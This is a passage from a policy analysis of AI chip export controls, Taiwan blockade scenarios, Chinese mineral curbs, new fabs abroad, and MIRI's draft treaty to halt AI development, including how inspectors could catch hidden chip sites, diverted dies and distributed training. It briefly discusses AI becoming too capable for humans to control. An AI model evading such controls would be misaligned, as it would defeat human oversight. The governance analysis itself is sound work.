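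The critics have a better argument about software, which is that the controls pushed Chinese developers to make theirs work on Huawei's chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. It has since adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, and Cunningham calculates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly serve all its users. Chinese developers would probably have done much less of this work if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. The gains so far are mainly in running models. For training, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascend chips, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

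The United States also still has leverage. Chinese companies rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than Chinese chipmakers had supplied in total. Moonshot still needs American chips, so the November 2026 rule worries it. But the United States could use this leverage only once, and companies that lose their rented chips will have another reason to buy from Huawei.

How successful the controls look in 2030 will depend on whether their goal was to keep China behind the United States or below a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the United States would still be far ahead. But it would also be more than half of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end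 of 2025. If the goal is to keep China from ever having as much computing power as the leading companies have today, the controls can only delay when China gets there.

Unsold Ascend chips, price cuts or idle lines at SMIC and CXMT would be signs that Huawei was running short of customers, and would strengthen the argument for selling China more chips.

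## Planning for Taiwan, retaliation and factories elsewhere

Other countries besides the United States can cut off AI chips. China could stop most of the world's production by blockading Taiwan, and it can withhold minerals that chipmakers need. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have leverage, and their interests often differ from those of the United States.

### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

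Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 62% to 97%. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of world capacity in 2024 at 62% for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. Such capacity figures include factories where Intel and Samsung make their own processors. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the advanced logic chips used for AI at about 90%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that Taiwan's share of high-end chips was 97%. Mickle calls this a slight overstatement in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

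The 90% figure fits AI chips best, but packaging makes the dependence even greater, because TSMC does its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan. In October 2025, Nvidia celebrated its first AI chip made in Arizona, but the die still had to go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone could use it.

### A blockade, month by month

A total Chinese blockade could stop all ships and planes from leaving Taiwan but leave the factories undamaged. Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely, partly because it could lead to war. China might begin with something milder, such as customs inspections.

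The first chips lost would be those still being made. In the last quarter of 2025 the industry had enough components for about 190,000 B300s a week. A logic wafer spends about 15 weeks in the fab, and Epoch AI assumes that the chip is sold about ten weeks after TSMC ships the wafer. At that rate, about 2.9 million chips would be on unfinished wafers and another 1.9 million in packaging, testing or assembly. Nearly all of the first group and much of the second would be in Taiwan. Some wafers would spoil if the fabs ran out of imported fuel or chemicals partway through.

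Chip stocks outside Taiwan wouldn't last long. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks. According to Mickle, a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association found that many of the biggest American technology companies could keep going for several months. AI companies probably have smaller reserves, because they install chips as fast as they can get them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the most advanced chips as hard to stockpile. Nvidia's $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026 equaled about 14 weeks of sales at cost, but it included unfinished chips and materials.

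The table assumes that six weeks' worth of finished chips are outside Taiwan and unsold when the blockade starts, and that data centres take three months to install what they buy. It uses the same growth rates as the earlier delay estimates, 2.5-fold a year for computing power and 3-fold for algorithms.

| Months since the blockade began | Computing power planned | Computing power with blockade | Delay to AI |
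|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 3 | 126 | 126 | None |
| 6 | 158 | 140 | 0.7 months |
| 12 | 250 | 140 | 3.5 months |
| 24 | 625 | 140 | 8.9 months |

Sellers would run out of chips after about six weeks, and data centres would switch on the last ones after about four and a half months. Installed chips would keep running, so AI services would continue and labs could still train large models. South Korean memory makers would have HBM but no logic dies to put beside it.

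If the fabs kept running during the blockade, TSMC could ship the trapped chips within weeks of its end. Bloomberg Economics expects that exports could take months to restart if the fabs had stopped. Replacing destroyed fabs would take years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's and could give China a decisive advantage. The argument holds for new chips, because Huawei makes its chips in China. But China would start far behind in total computing power. At the end of 2025 it had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, against about 17 million that other countries owned and didn't rent to Chinese companies. Closing that gap would take 17 years at Huawei's 2026 rate of 880,000 a year, and nearly two years at ten times that rate. A short blockade would slow American AI without putting China ahead in computing power, but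 a blockade lasting several years might put China ahead.

### Estimates of the economic loss

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year. It puts the cost of a blockade at 5.3% of world output, or almost $6 trillion.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed fall in output of phones and other advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
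| Assumed fall in output of cars and other products with older chips | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Assumed US–China trade | 50% tariffs | None |
| Loss of GDP, world | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Loss of GDP, United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Loss of GDP, China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Loss of GDP, Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |

The model's most important assumption is that a factory's output falls in proportion to its chip supply, because a car that lacks one essential chip can't leave the factory. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. The model also assumes each crisis lasts a full year, although Bloomberg Economics expects a real blockade to end much sooner. On the other hand, the model leaves out Chinese bans on mineral exports and may understate a crash in AI shares.

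Other estimates of a blockade are lower. Vision of Humanity puts the cost at $2.7 trillion, against $10 trillion for a full conflict. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, according to Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*. Rhodium Group calls its estimate conservative because it omits sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects. But the industry association's report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips alone would cut output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China. The US figure is more than three times Bloomberg's for a blockade, so these estimates give only a rough idea of the scale of the damage.

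### Whether TSMC deters an attack

People often call TSMC Taiwan's "silicon shield", on the theory that China won't attack an island whose chips its own economy needs. The estimates give this theory some support, because all those that cover both countries show China losing a larger share of its output than the United States. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* accepts that the fabs make war more damaging but doubts that they would prevent one. China wanted Taiwan before the island made chips, and CFR thinks it would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the consequences.

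Others worry that China might attack to capture the fabs. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that the fabs are a weak incentive to attack. TSMC depends on Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, so captured fabs would soon stop working. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that this network of suppliers deters China more than TSMC alone does. They also note reports that ASML and TSMC can disable EUV machines remotely.

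But fabs that China can't run deter it only if it wants to run them. If it wanted to deprive the United States of chips, idle fabs would achieve that. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that Chinese leaders might act if they believed AI was about to give the United States a lasting advantage. They still expect politics to matter most, and they list reasons for caution, including China's fragile economy and doubts about its army's readiness.

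Export controls increase this danger because China has less to lose from a halt in production if it can't buy the chips, and more to gain if the chips are keeping American AI ahead. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* therefore recommends selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Huawei order from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. China would then depend on Taiwan's factories and have a reason to protect them. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considers restricting tools even for older chips, which would also prolong China's reliance on imports. Pham and Scholten warn that broad controls push China to replace every foreign supplier, and prefer narrow ones with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal.

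So far, controls on AI chips have probably raised China's incentive to attack Taiwan only a little. They leave most of China's dependence in place, because its economy also needs Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, for example, buy phone processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek. Stratechery's remedy also depends on China being willing to buy, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed them. The controls would raise the incentive much more if China's leaders expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years.

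Nobody can put a reliable probability on an attack. McKinney and Harris (2024) think an invasion is likely within ten years because most of the old deterrents have weakened. Bloomberg Economics thinks that war is probably not imminent and that tension will most likely rise without a major crisis.

### China's mineral controls

China can also retaliate without acting against Taiwan. It refines over 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It has used export rules on these and other materials much as the United States uses its rules on chips.

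| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to the US, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials; stricter checks on graphite | Paused until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Licences, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, some battery materials, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

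In chipmaking, rare earths matter more for the machines than for the silicon. Dysprosium and terbium go into strong magnets for precise motors. Yttrium, another of the seven metals under the April rules, is used in coatings that protect the inside of etching chambers from plasma, which gradually wears the coatings away. Gallium and germanium go mainly into radio, power and optical chips. Factories use synthetic diamond, a superhard material, to cut and polish wafers.

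The October 2025 rules directly targeted advanced chips, calling for case-by-case review of exports used to make logic chips at 14 nm or finer, advanced memory, or the equipment for either. They also covered some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Even so, cutting off rare earths would probably reduce chip output slowly, because fabs use small quantities and can stockpile them.

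The threat of a cut-off changed American policy sooner than an actual cut-off would have affected chip production. In July 2025 the United States lifted its new restrictions on selling chip design software to China as part of a deal to restore rare earth supplies. Trump and Xi agreed a wider truce in South Korea that autumn. China paused its October rules for a year, and the United States paused a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 November 2026, China extended its pause by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that Washington also formalised the extension of the truce.

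This leverage seems to make Washington more careful about the size and timing of its controls, but not to stop it from adding new ones. The United States restricted the rental of AI chips to Chinese companies on 19 November and put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. China still announced the next day that it would keep allowing gallium and germanium exports (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect that China's leverage may shrink over time, as it would if other countries built their own mines and refineries.

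### Where the allies' interests differ

South Korea could act fastest, because Samsung and SK Hynix had 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A South Korean ban on HBM exports could halt most AI chip production within months, much sooner than a Dutch ban on EUV machines could. But both companies run large memory plants in China that need foreign equipment, so they would lose from the wider equipment controls that some in Washington want. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost South Korea 23% of its GDP, more than twice the world average.

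The Dutch government has to weigh ASML's sales to China against American pressure, and it has also faced Chinese retaliation. In late 2025 it issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order that November. Pham and Scholten warn that American tariff threats could push European governments towards a chip policy of their own.

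Japan supplies light-sensitive chemicals and many chipmaking machines, and depends on Chinese minerals. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on an export watch list and placed others under stricter controls. Global Times reports that Beijing presented this as a response to Japanese "remilitarization".

Taiwan wants to keep TSMC's best technology at home. Mickle describes an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest processes there first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to move to the United States, but Taiwan's government has called a shift that large impossible. CNAS (2026) says Pax Silica, an American initiative, has a vital role in coordinating allies' supply chains. Pax Silica will have to deal with each ally wanting more of the factories.

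### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. The company plans to invest $265 billion there, not the $365 billion President Trump mentioned at the ceremony, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The equipment dates in the table come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

| Plant | Process | Progress |
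|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Equipment from late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Equipment from September 2027, volume production by 2030 |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth and fifth fabs | Not stated | Early construction, no production date |
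| TSMC Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Early construction began in 2026, no production date |
| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Production planned for 2028 |
| Samsung, Texas | Advanced logic | Tesla signed as first customer in July 2025 |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | Test transistors in 2025, mass production planned for 2027 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab already produces chips in large volume. GeekRadar reports that it is making over 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If the chips average one square centimetre, that takes about 15,000 wafers a month, three quarters of the 20,000 a month that TSMC originally planned for the site.

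In an emergency, the US government could order the fab to make AI chips instead. Twenty thousand wafers a month would provide dies for about 370,000 B300s, nearly half of the monthly output in the blockade example. But packaging them would take about 23,000 CoWoS wafers a month, and Arizona doesn't have that capacity yet. In June, TSMC and the packaging company Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging there (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Until the new packaging lines open, packaging will limit how many AI chips Arizona can produce in a crisis much more than wafer supply will.

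Intel and Samsung could reduce the dependence on TSMC itself, but neither has attracted enough customers. The US government cut their subsidies by a combined $2.3 billion when orders didn't come, then took a 10% stake in Intel in August 2025. Nvidia has since invested $5 billion in Intel, and Apple has been evaluating its factories. Rapidus, which the Japanese government supports, has never made chips in volume. New fabs also have to compete for scarce chipmaking equipment.

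Price is a weak reason for AI companies to stay in Taiwan. American-made chips cost over 25% more, Mickle reports, but logic dies make up so little of an AI chip's price that this adds only about 80 cents to Nvidia's costs on a $100 sale. Losing that sale in a blockade would cost Nvidia about $75 in gross profit. Making the chip in Arizona would therefore pay for itself if the chance of a year-long blockade were above roughly 1% a year, provided that Arizona could also package it. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that many analysts put the chance of an invasion in the next decade at 10% or more, which is roughly 1% a year or more.

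Stratechery doubts that companies will pay to protect themselves against a war that may never come. It expects them to support Samsung and Intel only once they see how much revenue TSMC's limited capacity costs them. There are signs of this. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that shortages are sending work to other packaging firms and overseas fabs. Even so, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think meaningful American independence from Taiwan is unlikely before 2030. Mickle cites an industry forecast that the United States will make only 10% of the world's chips in 2030, about the same share as in 2020.

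### Resilience and control

More factories in more countries would make the supply of chips safer but harder to control. Withholding chips from a buyer requires every government with a capable supplier to cooperate. If each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all of them cooperate is 81% with two governments and 66% with four. TSMC's Arizona fabs don't add another government, because the United States already has authority over AI chips. Rapidus would give Japan a leading-edge foundry of its own. Still, all of these fabs need ASML's machines and American software, so the governments that control those inputs would keep much of their power over the new factories.

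The effect on Taiwan's safety is harder to judge. Pham and Scholten argue that the United States will be less willing to defend the island once it can make enough chips at home. They accept a TSMC fab in Arizona as a hedge but oppose moving the whole supply chain to America. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the same factories would reduce what China could gain by cutting off Taiwan, but that China might be tempted to act before they open. If so, the most dangerous years are those of partial independence from Taiwan's chips, which is a reason to finish the factories quickly.

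A packaging plant is the best place to start because it would let the existing Arizona fab supply finished AI chips during a blockade, while leaving most of the world's advanced wafer production in Taiwan. It would not reduce the need for minerals, since etching chambers in Arizona need the same yttrium as those in Taiwan.

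## Using chip supply to slow AI everywhere

The United States didn't design its export controls on China to slow AI as a whole, and during a shortage they mostly redirect chips to other buyers. A government that wanted to slow AI everywhere would have to restrain its own companies. Much of the burden would fall on the United States, because its companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to hold back TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Tokyo Electron and ASML while those firms have more orders than they can easily fill.

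### Reasons for and against a worldwide limit

Most supporters of slowing AI everywhere fear that companies will build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, makes this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI surpassed humans at every task. The paper argues that governments accept far less risk from nuclear plants.

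The team also argues that no country can solve the problem alone. It estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese developer would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

Some officials now share part of this worry. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that AI could become too capable for people to control, though it said it was highly uncertain. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Others would welcome a slowdown because they worry about unemployment, cyberattacks or the concentration of power.

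Many opponents consider the danger too speculative to justify giving up better medicine and faster economic growth. Others take the danger seriously but prefer another remedy, such as using AI to do the safety research or building defences against its misuse. The MIRI team replies that an AI able to solve the control problem might already be too dangerous to trust, and that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may remain cheaper than defending against them. These replies depend on guesses about systems nobody has built. The less likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, the harder it is to justify an agreement as strict as the one MIRI proposes.

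### What the draft agreement would require

Under MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and could adjust the limits.

| What the rule covers | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run |
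| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical uses |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chips in one place or network | 16 H100-equivalents, or the memory of 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are very strict. A model with 100 billion parameters could train on only about 1.7 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, and the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably used about 24 times as much. Developers could keep running such models but do little further training on them. The MIRI team set the limit low because nobody can tell in advance how much computation would produce a dangerous model.

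The limit on groups of chips follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit on groups by accident.

Governments would have 120 days to find larger groups of chips and place them in declared facilities. They would register each chip's location, type and, where possible, serial number, and update the register at least every 90 days. A company could keep its chips in its own large data centre if inspectors had access, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. Anyone moving AI chips would need approval and have to give two weeks' notice.

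Inspectors would monitor the production of new chips, including HBM, logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as key inputs such as EUV machines. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but each sale of equipment for making AI chips would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The MIRI team treats equipment more strictly because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

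The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, let developers train it across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Nvidia could still sell chips, but it could not freely develop faster ones.

Countries outside the coalition would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need permission to buy other chips from the 28 nm generation or newer, which include many chips for phones and cars. They could still rent monitored computing power unless the coalition forbade it. If a country continued banned AI work, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

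Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it makes most of the chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. The MIRI team points to nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chip inspections would be harder to arrange because China would share control of the inspection body, and Taiwan would have good reason to worry about giving Beijing information about TSMC's factories.

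### Milder designs

**A cap on yearly chip output**, an option in the MIRI draft, would slow AI without banning any particular training run. Holding production at last year's level would delay AI by about three months after one year, ten months after three and 19 months after five. These estimates use the same method as the earlier ones for chip shortages, and assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate and that no chips wear out.

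The cap would have to count computing power instead of chips. Counting HBM would be easier, since so few companies make it, but chip designers could respond by putting less memory beside each logic die.

Dividing the cap between countries would be the hardest part to negotiate. Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Halving both companies' output would preserve the American lead, while giving the United States and China equal allowances would remove most of it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI to get an agreement that binds both. A limit on the size of training runs partly avoids this problem, because both countries face the same limit and the one with more chips gives up more.

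**A register of large clusters** would show governments where most of the computing power is before owners have a strong reason to hide it, though it would not slow AI. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. The register could start with sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which are hard to conceal, and later include smaller ones.

**Chips sold on conditions** could be designed to stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. Members could then respond if one of them left the agreement. At the current growth rate, chips sold over the next two years would make up 84% of the world's computing power. But the other 16% would about equal today's entire stock, and the MIRI team argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of uncontrolled chips. The licensing hardware is also far from ready.

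**Preparing to halt later** would require the least sacrifice now. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, develop monitoring equipment, require AI companies to report their models' abilities, and exchange information with rivals about large data centres. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which could provide the trigger for a halt.

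The danger is that governments wait too long. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model, and difficult to reverse the spread of chips. Even if a model is kept secret, nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone, partly because the files are so small. Those of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte.

If governments are not yet willing to limit AI, the register and the preparations for a halt are the most sensible place to start. They would be useful even if governments never agreed to a halt.

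### Which violations inspectors would catch

*How to Catch a GPU*, by two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, divides verification into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping track of new chips and finding hidden ones. The table applies these categories to the MIRI draft and adds a fourth for banned research. The times are rough estimates based on how each method works.

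| Violation | Main ways to catch it | How soon | What could go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned training in a monitored data centre | Resident inspectors, power and network readings | Hours to days | Training disguised as permitted work |
| A false account of an approved training run | Running parts of it again | Days to weeks | Changes outside the parts checked |
| New chips missing from the records | Matching counts of dies, HBM and finished chips | Weeks to months | Small thefts, or dies reported as defective |
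| A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Satellites, power records, informants | Weeks if nobody disguises it | A well-disguised site |
| A hidden site of 1,000 or fewer | Sales records, informants | Months, or never | Possibly most such sites |
| Banned research | Interviews, informants | Months, or never | Small teams using ordinary computers |

Monitored chips are the easiest to control, because inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is doing can order it to switch off. Until monitoring technology improves, this will take many inspectors. In 2023 there were an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each power plant, and doing the same at those data centres would take up to 2,650 inspectors. Ansari finds that the technologies a treaty needs most, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic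 proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem. The next table shows how visible a hidden site would be and how quickly it could exceed a training limit, assuming its H100s run at 40% of their rated speed.

| H100s at the site | What an observer might see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge power supply and cooling system | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
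| 10,000 | Cooling towers, rare on a building this small | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 2 weeks | 40 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 5 months | 400 years |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore very hard to verify by searching for sites, since 1,000 hidden chips could exceed it in two weeks. A limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to verify, because breaking it within a year would take tens of thousands of chips, but it would allow training runs about 40 times as large as Kimi K3's. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four set a training limit. MIRI's is the lowest, and another is 10²⁵. The other two set the limit at 10²⁷ and also restrict the speed of a cluster, one to the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s and the other to roughly 50,000.

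### Hidden stocks

Even a very good search would miss many chips. If governments found 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they would still miss 200,000. Those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten weeks if they were gathered in one place. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

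The MIRI team proposes finding hidden sites by combining sales records, satellite images, power data, interviews and rewards for informants. A member would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. Inspectors might still arrive too late, because a hidden site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP before they got in. The chips would be hard to remove in a day, however.

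If no new chips reached hidden sites, the problem would shrink as the chips already there wore out, so a search would have to be thorough mainly in the first years. This is the best reply to the objection, but it depends on keeping algorithms from improving, since better algorithms would make the remaining chips more dangerous.

### Secret factories

A secret chip fab is less likely than secret data centres, because an advanced fab is very expensive and depends on machines that few companies make. Even if simpler fabs began to matter, *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that they would still be easier to find than the data centres using their chips.

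Diversion from a legal factory is a more serious risk. About 215 wafers would provide the dies for 4,000 B300s, equivalent to 10,000 H100s. A factory could also report good dies as defective. If it made the dies for 2.5 million B300s in a quarter at a yield of 60% but reported 58%, it could hide enough dies for about 83,000 B300s.

Inspectors would therefore have to count the scrap as well as the finished chips. The draft treats defective AI chips as working ones until an inspector certifies their destruction, and the same rule would have to cover bare dies. The HBM count provides another check, because anyone hiding those 83,000 chips would also have to hide the more than 660,000 memory stacks they would need.

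### Training spread over many sites

A developer could try to stay below the chip limit by connecting many small clusters over the internet. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s each, together worth about $50 million at 2025 prices, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in nine days if they worked at 40% of their rated speed. Slow connections would add to that time, but the clusters would still spend most of their time computing if they exchanged results only once every several hours. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB, which a connection of one gigabit per second can send in 19 minutes.

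The agreement would make this illegal, because it defines chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but violations would be harder to detect than to ban. The memory limit would help somewhat. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 16-chip cluster has room for a model of about 80 billion parameters unless the developer splits the model across sites or saves memory in some other way.

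Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but accepts that a skilled developer might disguise it. Governments could also lower the chip limit, though this would subject more universities and small companies to inspection. Sales records may be the most useful evidence, since a group that wanted 1,600 H100s would still have to buy them somewhere.

### Better algorithms

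Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on training, just as they weaken the fixed limits in export rules. If algorithms improved threefold every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over four years. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to a single chip within two and a half years.

This is why the MIRI team wants to restrict research as well as chips, although it says restricting research is normally a bad idea. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that far fewer are essential. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work. But a ban on publishing methods would also limit legitimate science, and a few people with ordinary computers might make progress unnoticed.

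AI's growing role in research weakens the plan further. Tracking human researchers does little good if a company can assign the same work to thousands of AI agents. A limit on chips alone could still slow progress for some years, but it could not hold AI at a fixed level.

### A sudden jump when limits end

Critics also worry that the progress delayed by a halt would arrive all at once when it ended. If the world banned large training runs for three years while chip production kept growing as before, computing power would increase about 16-fold. When the ban ended, developers could use all of it and make about 16 months of normal progress in the time it takes to train a model. If algorithms had also kept improving at their usual rate, developers would make the full three years of progress in that time.

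A production cap would make the jump smaller. If chip output stayed at the level of the year before the ban, computing power would be only 2.8 times as large after three years, and the jump would shrink to about six months of progress. Governments could also raise the training limit in steps and test the models at each step. A gradual end would work only if the agreement lasted long enough.

A member that left suddenly could cause the same jump. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in five months, well within the 12-month notice period. The MIRI team considered destroying all AI chips, which might force a country that left to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but rejected this because people would lose useful AI services. The team suggests shutdown switches that the United States and China could use on each other's chips, or moving the chips to other countries. Both ideas would make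 leaving harder, but would also give a rival the power to shut down a large part of a country's economy.

### Harm to useful AI services

The MIRI draft lets companies keep running existing models, so chatbots, translation and many business tools would still work. To prevent secret training, inspectors could slow the connections between chips, since training usually needs much faster connections than answering users does.

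Slow connections would not be enough on their own. Large models now often run on a rack of 72 GPUs with very fast connections between them. One rack of B300s working at 40% of its rated speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 80 days. Inspectors would still need to watch what each rack was doing, or have operators rerun samples of the work.

The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. The MIRI team wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Since then, AI has contributed to the faster progress at Anthropic, though METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much. An agreement signed today would therefore have to stop agents from doing AI research while letting them write other software, often with the same model on the same chips. Inspectors could permit only approved models or examine samples of the models' work, but either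 would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

People would also lose the benefits of better models. Exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars would reduce this loss, but many of the benefits may come from general models that the agreement would ban.

### Power in Washington and Beijing

The draft would give the United States and China a lot of power over everyone else. The Executive Council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members, and American and Chinese inspectors could refuse any training run above 10²² FLOP. Members would also have to accept military action against a country that broke the rules, as long as the action met the agreement's conditions.

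The MIRI team accepts that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because a handful of people at one company might end up controlling a superintelligence. It suggests narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. The argument persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. To anyone else, the agreement would be certain to concentrate power, in order to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

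South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some bargaining power because they supply things the coalition would need to control. They could demand seats on the council in return for their cooperation. More seats would make the agreement fairer but would also create more vetoes.

### The politics in December 2026

No major power has proposed anything close to the MIRI draft, which acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist. It suggests starting with hotlines and exchanges of information, then moving to advance notice of large training runs and finally to limits.

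The United States and China took a small step of this kind in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November, and to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress had urged them to discuss slowing the most advanced AI in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks.

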